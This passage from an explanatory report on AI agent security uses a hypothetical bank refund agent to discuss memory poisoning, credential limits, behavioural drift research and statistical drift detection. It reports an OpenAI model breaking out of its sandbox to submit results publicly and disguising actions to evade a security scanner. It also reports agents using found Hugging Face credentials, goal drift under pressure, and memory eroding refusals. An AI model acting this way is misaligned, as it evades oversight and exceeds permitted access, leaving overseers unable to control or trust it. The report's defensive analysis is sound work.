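*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the new task and *ρ* is the retrieval method. Each session thus depends on the memory left by the one before. In the benchmark, an attacker inserts hostile text once, in a single session, and can't change the later requests or tool results. Any later effect must therefore come through what the agent stored.

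Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent's memory contains a false note during one month in ten. In those months 1% of tasks lead to an unauthorised action, and in the other months none do, so the long-run average is 0.1%. At 3,000 tasks a month, the chance of any unauthorised action in a given month is about 10%, compared with 95% if every task independently had a 0.1% risk. But a month with the false note has about 30 unauthorised actions. Tests that start with an empty memory would not reveal the problem.

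### Experiments on corrupted and leaking memory

*MemPoison* (2026) tested this weakness in ten agents. Their task accuracy ranged from 91% to 97% without poisoned memories. When the researchers added poisoned memories and used no defences, the agents' responses shifted towards the attacker's chosen answer in 55% to 67% of cases.

False memories from tools or other agents did more damage than those from users, so for the refund agent, a hotel's web page or a message from the receipt-reading sub-agent could be more dangerous than a customer's claim. The benchmark consists of deliberate attacks, so its results don't measure how often an ordinary deployed agent would go wrong.

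Memory design also affects the risk. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, and found that in both, hostile instructions stored in one session could influence a later one. Hermes was substantially more vulnerable, partly because it automatically loads a copy of its memory into its instructions at the start of each session. A false entry can therefore reach the model even if it is unrelated to the new task.

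Memory can also leak information without an attacker. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) compared conversations with and without memory, in which Claude Sonnet 5 played the user and the support models came from other developers. It measured leakage, meaning the personal details that could be inferred about the user. By the later sessions, leakage was higher with memory for every model tested. The simulated users wrote fewer words in those conversations, so the increase came from what they disclosed rather than how much they wrote.

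Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as judge and evaluator, which could have biased the results. However, the researchers found that memory still raised both leakage and quality when they gave the user-side roles to another model. They also ran a pilot with eight people, whom they told not to state the personal details in question. For all eight, more of these details were first inferred while the memory was on. The sample is very small, but the result is consistent with the simulations.

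### Provenance, expiry and separation of memory

Memory provenance is a record of where each stored item came from. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security agent whose memory contains a false note that one type of alert is "always benign". The agent could then repeatedly ignore real attacks, even though its model and tools worked properly. The paper recommends that agents accept critical evidence only if it is signed or comes from a verified source. The refund agent could be set to apply a note about refund policy only if it came from the bank's policy database, and to treat a customer's account of the policy as an unverified claim.

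Provenance takes work to maintain because memory systems may merge facts from several conversations into one note. That note would need to keep all its sources, or a customer's claim could be mistaken for bank policy. A verified source can also be wrong, so provenance is most useful for deciding which notes need checking and, after an error, for finding other notes from the same source.

An expiry date limits how long a false note can do harm. The UALM framework for hospitals, for instance, controls how long agents keep patient information. With a 30-day limit, one false note could affect up to 10,000 of the refund agent's requests. A seven-day limit would reduce that to about 2,300, but the agent would also forget useful facts sooner, such as which hotels often bill twice. The period should run from the date of the original evidence. Otherwise, an agent could keep a false note forever by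 saving it again each time it was used.

Separation keeps one person's information from reaching another. The survey on memory security describes experiments with simulated users in which an agent retrieved other people's entries from a common store. Each of three measures could block this kind of leak:

- dividing the store by user
- filtering entries by owner before retrieval
- checking the owner of each retrieved entry before the agent uses it

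This is a good defence against mixing up customers, but it wouldn't prevent the leakage in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, where an agent that knows a customer well can draw out more about her.

Removing memory altogether would make agents perform worse. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, found that memory improved the completeness of their work by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points, depending on how strongly their instructions emphasised privacy. Memory also reduced inappropriate disclosures in messages between agents, although the benchmark found information crossing between users. Dividing the store should harm performance less than removing it, but the refund agent would lose anything useful it had learned from other customers' cases. The bank could keep a shared store for facts about merchants and separate ones for facts about customers.

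Telling the agent to ignore suspicious notes is the easiest option, but it isn't reliable. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store fabricated memories that could affect a later conversation. Defences written into the prompt worked inconsistently across models and against attacks that adapted to them. *Hidden in Memory* recommends controls on what an assistant stores, retrieves and includes in its response. For the refund agent, the harness could block any stored note that would change a payment limit.

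### Limits on time and budget

The harness can limit an agent's steps, running time or spending. If a refund normally takes 20 steps, the bank might stop the agent after 60 and pass the case to an employee. This would also break the loop of hand-offs that the five-country guidance gives as an example of a structural risk. The limit has to cover sub-agents too, because three sub-agents with 60 steps each could still use 180 on one refund.

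A limit on each task does little to stop an agent that restarts itself, so the bank would also need a limit on the daily total. UALM's expiry date for the whole agent limits it over a longer period. All these limits leave some legitimate work unfinished. For example, an agent might credit a customer's account but reach its limit before recording the refund, and the next agent might then pay her again. The harness should finish or reverse any payment in progress before stopping the agent.

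The October guide also recommends single-use infrastructure. The organisation creates a fresh environment for each run and deletes it afterwards, which removes any files and scheduled jobs the agent left inside. Jobs that the agent created in another system, such as the bank's central scheduler, would remain. The bank would also have to rebuild the environment for every run and keep the logs elsewhere. That extra work may be worthwhile for an agent that writes code but excessive for one that only looks up charges.

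### Short-lived access and NIST's identity tenets

An agent's key can keep working for years after the agent finishes a one-minute task. Fisher explains that anyone who obtains a static key can use it, and that organisations often leave keys exposed in configuration files and logs. Many organisations already use short-lived agents but give them credentials that last longer. Kantara warns of orphaned identities, which remain after an organisation retires the agent.

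Leftover credentials are more dangerous when agents look for them. Fisher warns that even an agent with narrow permissions may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more access. Something similar happened when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Biometric Update's account of an investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, the agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

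The ten identity tenets in Booth's October post for NIST would limit such access. Biometric Update summarises them as a set of connected requirements:

- Each agent has its own identity, which is distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The rules on what an agent may do are separate from its own decisions about what to try.
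- A record that the agent can't alter, and that reveals any tampering, shows what it did.

If the refund agent has its own identity instead of using an employee's login, the bank can revoke the agent's access without locking out the employee. Separating rules from decisions amounts to the fixed check outside the model that Perplexity and CrowdStrike argued for. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that organisations should apply the tenets together, according to the risk of what the agent does.

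Short-lived credentials require more administration. If each one lasts 15 minutes, a refund agent that works around the clock needs 96 a day, and it stops if the renewal system fails. But a thief could use a stolen credential for at most 15 minutes unless he could renew it, which he might do by also stealing the second token that some systems give the agent for obtaining new credentials. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, calls such a refresh token a long-lived secret by another name. He suggests tying credentials to one machine so that copies are useless elsewhere, or using a proxy that adds them to requests without showing them to the agent.

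Thakker also points out that neither short lifetimes nor a proxy will stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. The refund agent could still pay fraudulent claims below $200 during its 15-minute lifetime. A proxy can make matters worse if it attaches credentials to every request without checking the agent's permissions.

Delegation complicates revocation because a sub-agent may hold its own credential. If the bank revokes only the main agent's access, the sub-agent that reads receipts could still open customers' files. Fisher describes emerging standards, such as Transaction Tokens, meant to narrow permissions as they pass from one agent to the next. Asking a person to approve each new permission would be simpler, but Fisher warns of consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. Asking them to approve one plan for the whole task would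 require fewer decisions.

In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that the October guide has less on access after launch. He objects that the guide's monitoring covers the model, harness, host computer and network but omits identities and access tokens. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the gap matters to a deployer. If the bank rents the whole agent from a vendor, it may not see the agent's internal steps, but its own payment system still records which identity made each payment.

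### Persistent effort in OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's report of 20 July 2026 describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known mathematical claim, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, so its ability to keep working was valuable. OpenAI limited the model to monitored internal use and still observed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed.

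In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. When its sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, blocked outside access, it spent an hour finding a weakness and then submitted the results. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already used the method in their own submissions.

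The conflicting instructions partly explain why the model chose GitHub, but they don't excuse it for getting around the block. Persistence also made the model more likely to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of finding a weakness, two attempts would succeed about 1% of the time, and 200 attempts about 63%. A real agent may learn from its failures, which could raise the odds further.

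In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner stopped its first attempt, so it disguised what it was doing and said in its comments to the user that it was trying to avoid the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions wasn't enough, because each step could look acceptable while the steps together led to something the company wouldn't have approved.

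OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests, with trajectories closer in length to those in real use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, after finding that its models became worse at this as a task went on.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has examined it.
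- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, see the actions taken and follow the monitor's interventions.

The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. In one, the model tried to enter computers assigned to other employees without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. The low rating seems generous in the second case, since the harm was small partly because the command failed.

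OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions, unwanted actions or false alarms there were. It also acknowledges that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so some of the improvement could be due to chance. The result applies to one model in limited internal use, and the Hugging Face attack shows that OpenAI's agents could still get out of control elsewhere.

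The five-country guidance also calls for monitoring an agent's steps, but monitoring whole trajectories is expensive. It requires storing and analysing long logs, and false alarms interrupt useful work. OpenAI says it made its first version deliberately conservative and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. If a monitor wrongly paused 1% of the refund agent's cases, employees would have to examine 100 cases a month.

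For an agent with a narrow task, simple rules about sequences of actions can provide some of the same protection. The bank's payment system could add up all the refunds on one charge and require approval once the total exceeds $200. It would then stop the second $150 payment without any analysis of why the agent made it.

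## What behavioural drift is and what experiments show

A cap on the total refund for one charge would stop the refund agent from paying $300 in two parts, but the bank still wouldn't know why an agent that used to ask for approval had begun to avoid it. Behavioural drift is a change like this, away from the behaviour that the bank approved. Researchers have produced it in real models in several ways, but their experiments don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

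### Reference, change and judgement

Suppose the refund agent checked the hotel's booking record in 98% of disputed stays during its approval tests, but in only 70% of the same test cases six months later. The measured change is a fall of 28 percentage points from the approval results, which serve as the reference. The bank must still judge whether the change matters. Here it does, because customers could get refunds for nights they stayed. The bank could measure a shift to shorter emails just as easily, but would have little reason to act on it.

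To separate drift from similar problems, let πₜ(*a* | *x*) be the probability that the agent, at time *t*, responds to request *x* with the series of actions *a*. Behavioural drift is a lasting change in π that matters to the organisation. π can change even if the model doesn't, because the harness also sends the model instructions, stored notes and the earlier part of the session. These are all part of the agent, while *x* contains only the customer's request and the facts of the case.

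| Problem | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural drift | The agent's response to the same request | The agent stops checking booking records |
| Data drift | The requests | Customers dispute more subscriptions and fewer hotel bills |
| Concept drift | The right response | The bank shortens the period for claims, but the agent applies the old one |
| Random variation | Nothing lasting | The agent accepts a claim today and refuses an identical one tomorrow, as it sometimes did in the approval tests |
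| Original fault | Only what the bank knows | The agent has always sent hotels too much customer data |
| Legitimate adaptation | The response, with the bank's approval | The bank tells the agent to stop asking for receipts under $20 |

Random variation can look like drift. If the approved agent wrongly pays one claim in 200, the bank should expect two or three wrong payments in a sample of 500 claims. Even if the agent has not changed, about 11% of such samples would contain five or more.

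The bank can check whether a fault was there from the start by running the same case through a saved copy of the approved agent. If the old copy also sends the hotel too much data, the agent hasn't drifted, and the approval tests missed the fault.

Researchers don't all use the term this way. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses "behavioral drift" only for new strategies that an agent develops, and has separate terms for a gradual departure from the task's intent (semantic drift) and a breakdown in cooperation between agents (coordination drift). All three count as behavioural drift here if they depart from what the organisation has approved.

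### Testing the definition

An agent's results can get worse even if its behaviour doesn't change. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays 0.2% of hotel claims and 2% of subscription claims. If subscriptions rise from 5% to 40% of its work, its overall error rate triples, from 0.29% to 0.92%. This is data drift, because the agent treats each kind of claim as it did before. The bank should still review its approval of the agent, because that approval was based on a different mix of claims.

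A more awkward case is an agent that breaks a policy because it has learned what a user wants. A frequent traveller might complain whenever his bank's agent asks for a receipt, so the agent stores a note and stops asking him. He would call this good service, but the bank would call it drift because it approved an agent that asks for receipts. Whoever owns the risk has to set the baseline for judging drift. If the bank had allowed the agent to adapt its tone to each customer but not its checks, the agent could legitimately greet him more warmly but would still have to ask for receipts.

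Finally, a series of acceptable steps may form an unacceptable pattern. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of five consecutive transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. One such transfer is normal, but together they may be an attempt to stay below a regulatory threshold. Comparing the agent's behaviour with a reference that recorded only the size of each payment would reveal no change, so the reference must also describe sequences. If the agent had made payments this way since its first day, the pattern would be an original fault rather than drift.

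### Pressure from a competing goal

An agent may be instructed to pursue one goal but encounter reasons in its daily work to pursue another. The refund agent has to apply the bank's policy, but most of the messages it reads come from people who want money. If those messages gradually come to influence its decisions more than the policy does, this is called goal drift.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed an experiment on behavioural drift that other researchers have since built on. An agent manages a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. Its system prompt, the standing instructions the harness sends the model, states a goal such as maximising profit. News articles and emails then argue for lower carbon emissions but never directly order the agent to change its goal. Each stock suits one goal or the other, so the agent's purchases show which one it is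 pursuing. The drift score compares these purchases with those made in a run without pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its stated goal without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When given a simple statement of the profit goal, the models scored from 0.51 to 0.93. When assigned the emissions goal and pressured towards profit, they scored from 0.25 to 0.37. A more forceful system prompt, which told the agent to ignore the other objective completely, significantly reduced drift in every model. Emails that presented the competing goal as a way to help someone caused more drift than blunt demands. By analogy, a customer's story of hardship might affect the refund agent more than an order to ignore the policy.

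These results are now mainly of historical interest. Arike and colleagues advised against using the tests to compare future models, because the best model they tested already drifted so little in some settings. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. None of these showed more than minor fluctuations over 30 simulated quarters of pressure. All of them had a strongly worded prompt, so the result may not hold for an agent with vague instructions.

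Newer models did worse in a more realistic test. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming tasks and a rule that favoured one value over another. In one version, the rule told the agent to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of repeating it before sensitive operations. Comments in the code argued that this was insecure. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks, so harder tasks at the end can't explain the increase in violations.

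The effect depended on the model and the direction of the pressure. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly moved towards security and privacy, and resisted comments that argued against them. Grok Code Fast 1 moved the other way in one test and exported user records without anonymising them, although its rule required anonymity.

Drift scores measure how far an agent departs from its assigned goal, but they don't show whether the departure is harmful. A security team might welcome an agent that refuses to skip a login check. But the agent changed its behaviour because of comments that could have been false, and an attacker who can edit the code could invent a security problem to stop it from following a legitimate instruction. Menon and colleagues also ran a hospital test in which the assigned goal was to put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest first.

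The coding study was also limited by its small codebases, ten runs per setting and somewhat artificial rules that forced a choice between two options. Some agents also broke a rule without any pressure. A second model that checked for deliberate violations didn't find the same pattern in those cases, so they may have been mistakes.

### Long contexts

A model's context is everything it receives when it chooses its next action. During a long session, the context fills with earlier requests, tool results and the agent's own responses. The original instructions could lose influence because they are far back in the text, or because the agent copies the pattern of its recent behaviour.

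Arike and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They first told agents to pursue profit temporarily and then return to the real goal of low emissions. All four models drifted more after a longer temporary phase, though by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but it sometimes failed to sell all those it already held. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action.

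The researchers then replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token, which kept the context the same length but removed the examples of profit-seeking. Drift was much lower in almost every case. In another version, they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random text, and drift increased with the number of these meaningless examples. This suggests that agents were copying patterns and that distance alone mattered less. However, most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, and all four models are old.

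More recent results also show problems in long sessions. Menon and colleagues found that most models drifted more after a 32-step temporary phase than after a 16-step one. OpenAI saw its models lose track of instructions during long tasks. Neither result shows whether pattern-copying is the cause. If it is, a refund agent that has approved 200 easy claims in one session might be too ready to approve the next, and starting a new session for each customer would help.

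### Behaviour inherited from other agents

Agents often continue work that another agent began. The second agent reads the first one's messages and actions as part of its context, so it may treat a bad decision as an example to follow.

Menon and colleagues tested this by letting GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps in the trading simulation, then giving its whole history to a newer model, which continued for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the same pressure when they started from scratch, but when given this history they generally adopted the drift and made it worse. Versions of the models that reason before they act did better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning still tended to identify the right goal without pursuing it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal.

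In a harder version, the newer model took over after a 32-step temporary phase and ten further steps. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. The equivalent for the refund agent would be applying the correct policy to new claims but leaving a colleague's wrongly approved payments in the queue.

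A simple test of obedience would not reliably predict these results. In one such test, each model received a system prompt with one goal and a user message with the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt better than most, yet it was among the models most prone to inherited drift. The standard Gemini model often followed the user in this test but reliably adopted a new goal in another. A bank should therefore test its agents with realistic histories from other agents, including bad ones.

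The main takeover experiment used a single drifting history from GPT-4o mini, which is much weaker than the models that took over. Inherited drift was also less of a problem in the hospital simulation, where only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after the simpler takeover. Menon and colleagues think the simulation's smaller range of possible actions may explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

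### Silent updates to the model or instructions

FINOS warns that a developer may change a rented model or its hidden instructions without notice, in which case π can change overnight. Marín and Chaudhary include model updates and prompt changes among the causes of silent drift, but they leave quantitative tests of their governance system to later work. An update can almost certainly change an agent's behaviour, but their paper does not show how large or how frequent such changes are.

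Menon and colleagues show how much a small change in instructions can matter. They compared two system prompts that differed only in whether they explicitly required the model to use the whole budget, including money already invested in stocks. GPT-5 mini followed its goal perfectly when the prompt included this requirement, but not when it was left out. Most other models changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse with the requirement included.

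Agents can also fail to follow a change in their instructions. The researchers had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually did too. If the bank changed its refund policy halfway through a long session, some agents might therefore keep applying the old one and so depart from the newly approved behaviour.

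### Accumulated memory

An agent with memory can learn from earlier cases, but it may learn the wrong lesson. If customers give high ratings after refunds, the agent will associate refunds with success in its notes. It may then issue more refunds, although the bank never changed the policy.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports almost exactly this in a customer service simulation. An agent based on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of requests and stored its experiences. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test questions. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs from rounds 50 to 60 included an unreasonable refund that the agent had granted and for which it had received a high rating. With only ten test questions, one different answer changes the unsafe rate by ten percentage points, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.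 The abruptness still matters, because a bank that expected gradual drift could miss a sudden change.

In a larger test, the researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each had a history of actions and feedback, followed by a new request. All seven models gave safe answers without the history, but when it was included, models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made harmful choices in more than 60% of cases, picking actions that had earned good feedback at the expense of the user or the organisation. In one example, a medical agent reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the histories, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent's own memory would mislead it.

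Memory also weakened a coding agent's refusals. The agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, built up a set of strategies from ordinary programming problems. Adding these strategies to its context lowered its refusal rate for harmful code requests from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of adding a lot of programming text to the context.

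An instruction to treat memories as references, not rules, raised the coding agent's refusal rate to 66.9%. In the tests with feedback, it reduced unsafe answers from an average of 71.8% to 51.4%. This simple change helps, but the agents remain much less safe than they were without the memories.

### Self-modification of models, tools and workflows

Some agents change more than their notes. Shao and colleagues divide an agent into four parts that can change: the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. After each task, an update rule can alter any of them based on the agent's trajectory and the feedback it received. Designers usually choose the rule to improve performance, so the agent may lose safe behaviour that its performance score doesn't measure.

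The researchers compared models before and after training on tasks the models had generated themselves. Every model became less safe, even though the data the researchers examined contained no explicitly harmful content. Safety declined gradually in a separate run of 200 training steps with two small Qwen2.5 models. A computer-use agent that chose its own training tasks lost some of its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. Brief safety training afterwards restored only part of the lost safety in the one model the researchers tried it on.

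A bank that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but the bank's agent might still change its own workflow. In another experiment, an optimiser spent 20 rounds improving how an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B solved programming problems. The final workflow looked harmless: it made three separate attempts at a problem and combined them into one answer. But the agent's refusal rate for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most dangerous.

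The evidence on tools is less clearly about drift. Shao and colleagues gave agents based on eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. The agents could build a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, where security mattered more. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack an archive and later use it, without a check, on an archive designed to overwrite system files. This is a serious weakness, but the same agents might have written equally unsafe programs when first deployed. The behaviour counts as drift if the organisation approved an agent with a fixed set of tools and the agent then added its own.

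### The two-week live study

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in conditions closer to real use. Six agents ran continuously, each on its own virtual machine, with memory, email and a shared chat server. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They could run commands and edit their own operating instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The paper describes eleven cases of failure.

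In most cases where an agent gave away information, the fault seems to have been there from the start. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but disclosed it when he asked for the full email. Another sent a list of 124 emails to someone other than its owner. The study doesn't compare these agents with an approved baseline, so there is no evidence that they would have behaved better on the first day.

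One case comes closer to drift. An agent called Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. He rejected each apology as inadequate and demanded more. Ash removed names from its memory, revealed what it had changed, agreed to leave the server and stopped responding to other users, but it refused to delete its whole memory. When its owner told it to stay, it agreed at once. Its behaviour changed a great deal in one conversation, and some of the deletions would have affected later conversations. The researcher's appeal to harm resembles the emails that worked best in the 2025 trading experiment.

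In another case, a researcher told two agents to respond to each other's messages and ask follow-up questions. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Nobody had given them a stopping point, so by continuing they were arguably following their instructions. The agents also began to design a system for coordinating agents, and one scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. These additions are better evidence of goal drift than the length of the conversation.

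People can easily misjudge such a loop. In an earlier incident, an owner saw agents replying to each other repeatedly, panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

The study shows that such failures can happen with recent models and ordinary tools, but Shapira and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate how often. Most of the agents' actions began with a human request, many researchers were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The agents also resisted some attacks, including a request to help send emails under a false identity.

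### Simulated businesses and simulated drift

Vending-Bench, from early 2025, can test whether a model remains competent over a much longer period by having it run a simulated vending machine business. Menon and colleagues cite it as evidence that even capable models can fail catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens. The result predates the newer models in their own study, so it is weak evidence of what current agents would do. Also, an agent that forgets to restock a machine may have lost track of its work without adopting a different goal.

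Rath's simulation is further from a real agent. He modelled 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance, with agents meant to resemble GPT-4 and Claude 3-series models. He used the first 20 interactions in each workflow as the baseline and combined 12 measures, such as tool choice and agreement between agents, into one stability index. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. Drifted systems completed 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

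These figures come from Rath's simulation and don't measure deployed agents. Rath set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters, which are not in the paper but which he offers on request. Some of the comparison is also circular. The stability index includes how often a person has to intervene, and Rath then reports that systems with a low index need more than three times as many interventions.

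The simulation is still useful for deciding what to test. If each of the refund agent's 20 steps on a case counted as an interaction, a median onset of 73 interactions would fall in the fourth case of a continuous session. A bank could check that prediction in an afternoon. Rath also reports that systems with explicit long-term memory were more stable, while Shao and colleagues found that memory made real models less safe. Both could be true, because an agent can behave consistently but unsafely.

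Marín and Chaudhary give Rath's numbers more weight than they deserve. They cite them under the heading of "observed data", alongside the live study, to argue that without adaptive controls, an agent will cross at least one safety limit within hundreds of operations of its first breakdown. A simulation and a set of hand-picked failures can't establish that timescale.

### Strength of the evidence for each cause

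The evidence is strongest for accumulated memory and inherited behaviour as causes of drift. For both, researchers tested the same real models with and without the suspected cause and found large differences. There is also good evidence for pressure from a competing goal, but its effect varies more. With clear instructions, newer models resisted it in the trading simulation, while some gave way in the coding tests.

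Long contexts appear to cause problems even in recent models, but the explanation that agents copy their own past behaviour is based mostly on tests of models from 2024. The experiments on retraining and workflows also used real models, though mostly older or smaller ones. Silent updates are almost certain to change some agents, but none of these experiments compared an agent before and after a real update by its developer. The main figures for slow deterioration among several agents over months come from Rath's simulation.

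The newest model in any of these experiments is Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, and most of the controlled tests were short compared with ordinary use. Shao and colleagues saw a sudden collapse in a test of 100 customer service rounds, which would take the refund agent about seven hours.

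## How drift is detected

If the refund agent's behaviour changed in a single afternoon, an annual review would come too late. To notice drift sooner, the bank has to keep comparing the agent's behaviour with its baseline, the recorded behaviour of the agent the bank approved. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but it is harder to decide what to record, how big a difference should raise an alarm, and when to replace the baseline.

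### The procedure

1. Choose what to record. For the refund agent, this could include tool calls, refusals, cases it passes to employees, spending, and the accounts and systems it opens.
2. Build a baseline from the approval tests and a few weeks of closely supervised live work.
3. Compare recent behaviour with the baseline at regular intervals.
4. Set a threshold for how large a difference must be before someone looks into it.
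5. Investigate each alarm by reading recent cases and rerunning old ones.
6. Renew the baseline after an approved change, such as a new tool, and keep the old one.

A bank can detect drift only in behaviour it has logged. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), an early monitoring design from Barclays' model risk team, recommends recording three kinds of event: an agent's reasoning (setting a goal, reading a memory), its actions (calling a tool, asking for access) and its interactions with others (starting a sub-agent, passing a case to a person). A bank that rents its agent may be able to see only the actions. *MI9* also keeps a separate baseline for each goal, so that switching from refunds to fraud reports doesn't in itself trigger an alarm.

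Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.8% of violations in 1,033 synthetic scenarios. However, Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results, so the result is weak evidence of how well MI9 would work on live agents.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the bank tries the refund agent in a small business-card programme, where it makes about 500 tool calls a week and needs approval for refunds of $100 or more. In the baseline, 60% of calls are look-ups, 30% are messages and 10% are refunds. This week, 50% are look-ups, 30% are messages and 20% are refunds.

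A common measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ),

where *p*ₖ is this week's share of calls of type *k* and *q*ₖ is the baseline share. The result is zero when the shares are identical and positive otherwise. For the refund agent,

*D* = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.047.

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the same difference is 0.068 bits.

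This number is hard to interpret on its own because any small sample will differ from the baseline by chance. To account for this, the bank can multiply the divergence by twice the number of calls. If the agent hasn't changed and its calls are independent, the result will exceed 5.99 only about 5% of the time. This threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, since two of the three shares determine the third. The result is 47.5 with 500 calls, well above the threshold, but only 4.75 with 50 calls, so the same shift would go undetected. The bank would need at least 64 calls to detect it, and a result below the threshold from a smaller sample doesn't show that the agent is stable.

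The calculation also treats the baseline as exact. If the baseline comes from only 500 calls, it also contains chance variation, and a test that allows for this gives 21.5 instead of 47.5. Wang and colleagues use a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set of shares with the average of the two. For the refund agent it is 0.01077 nats, and multiplying this by 2,000, twice the combined number of calls, gives the same 21.5.

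The KL formula divides by zero if the agent uses a new tool, such as a web browser that never appears in the baseline. Marín and Chaudhary avoid this by adding a small amount to the count in every category, but the browser still needs a category. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a representation that counts only calls to known tools, so a run that uses only new tools looks like one with no calls.

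Comparing shares also misses some changes completely. If the agent made twice as many calls of every type, or doubled the size of its refunds, the divergence would be zero, so the bank should also compare totals and amounts.

### Dependent calls and seasonal changes

Calls within a case aren't independent. A customer who disputes several charges may cause a run of look-ups, and a refund usually leads to a message. If each case takes ten calls, 500 calls come from only 50 cases. If all the calls in a case were of the same type, they would carry no more information than 50 independent calls, and the result would fall back to 4.75. Dependence can also make the calls more informative. If every case had exactly six look-ups, three messages and one refund, the shares would never vary by chance, so even a small change would be meaningful.

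The bank can deal with this by sampling whole cases. It draws 50 cases at random from the baseline, calculates their divergence from the full baseline, and repeats this several thousand times. It then sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the draws exceed. This method is still imperfect, because one hotel's billing fault can produce a hundred similar cases in a week.

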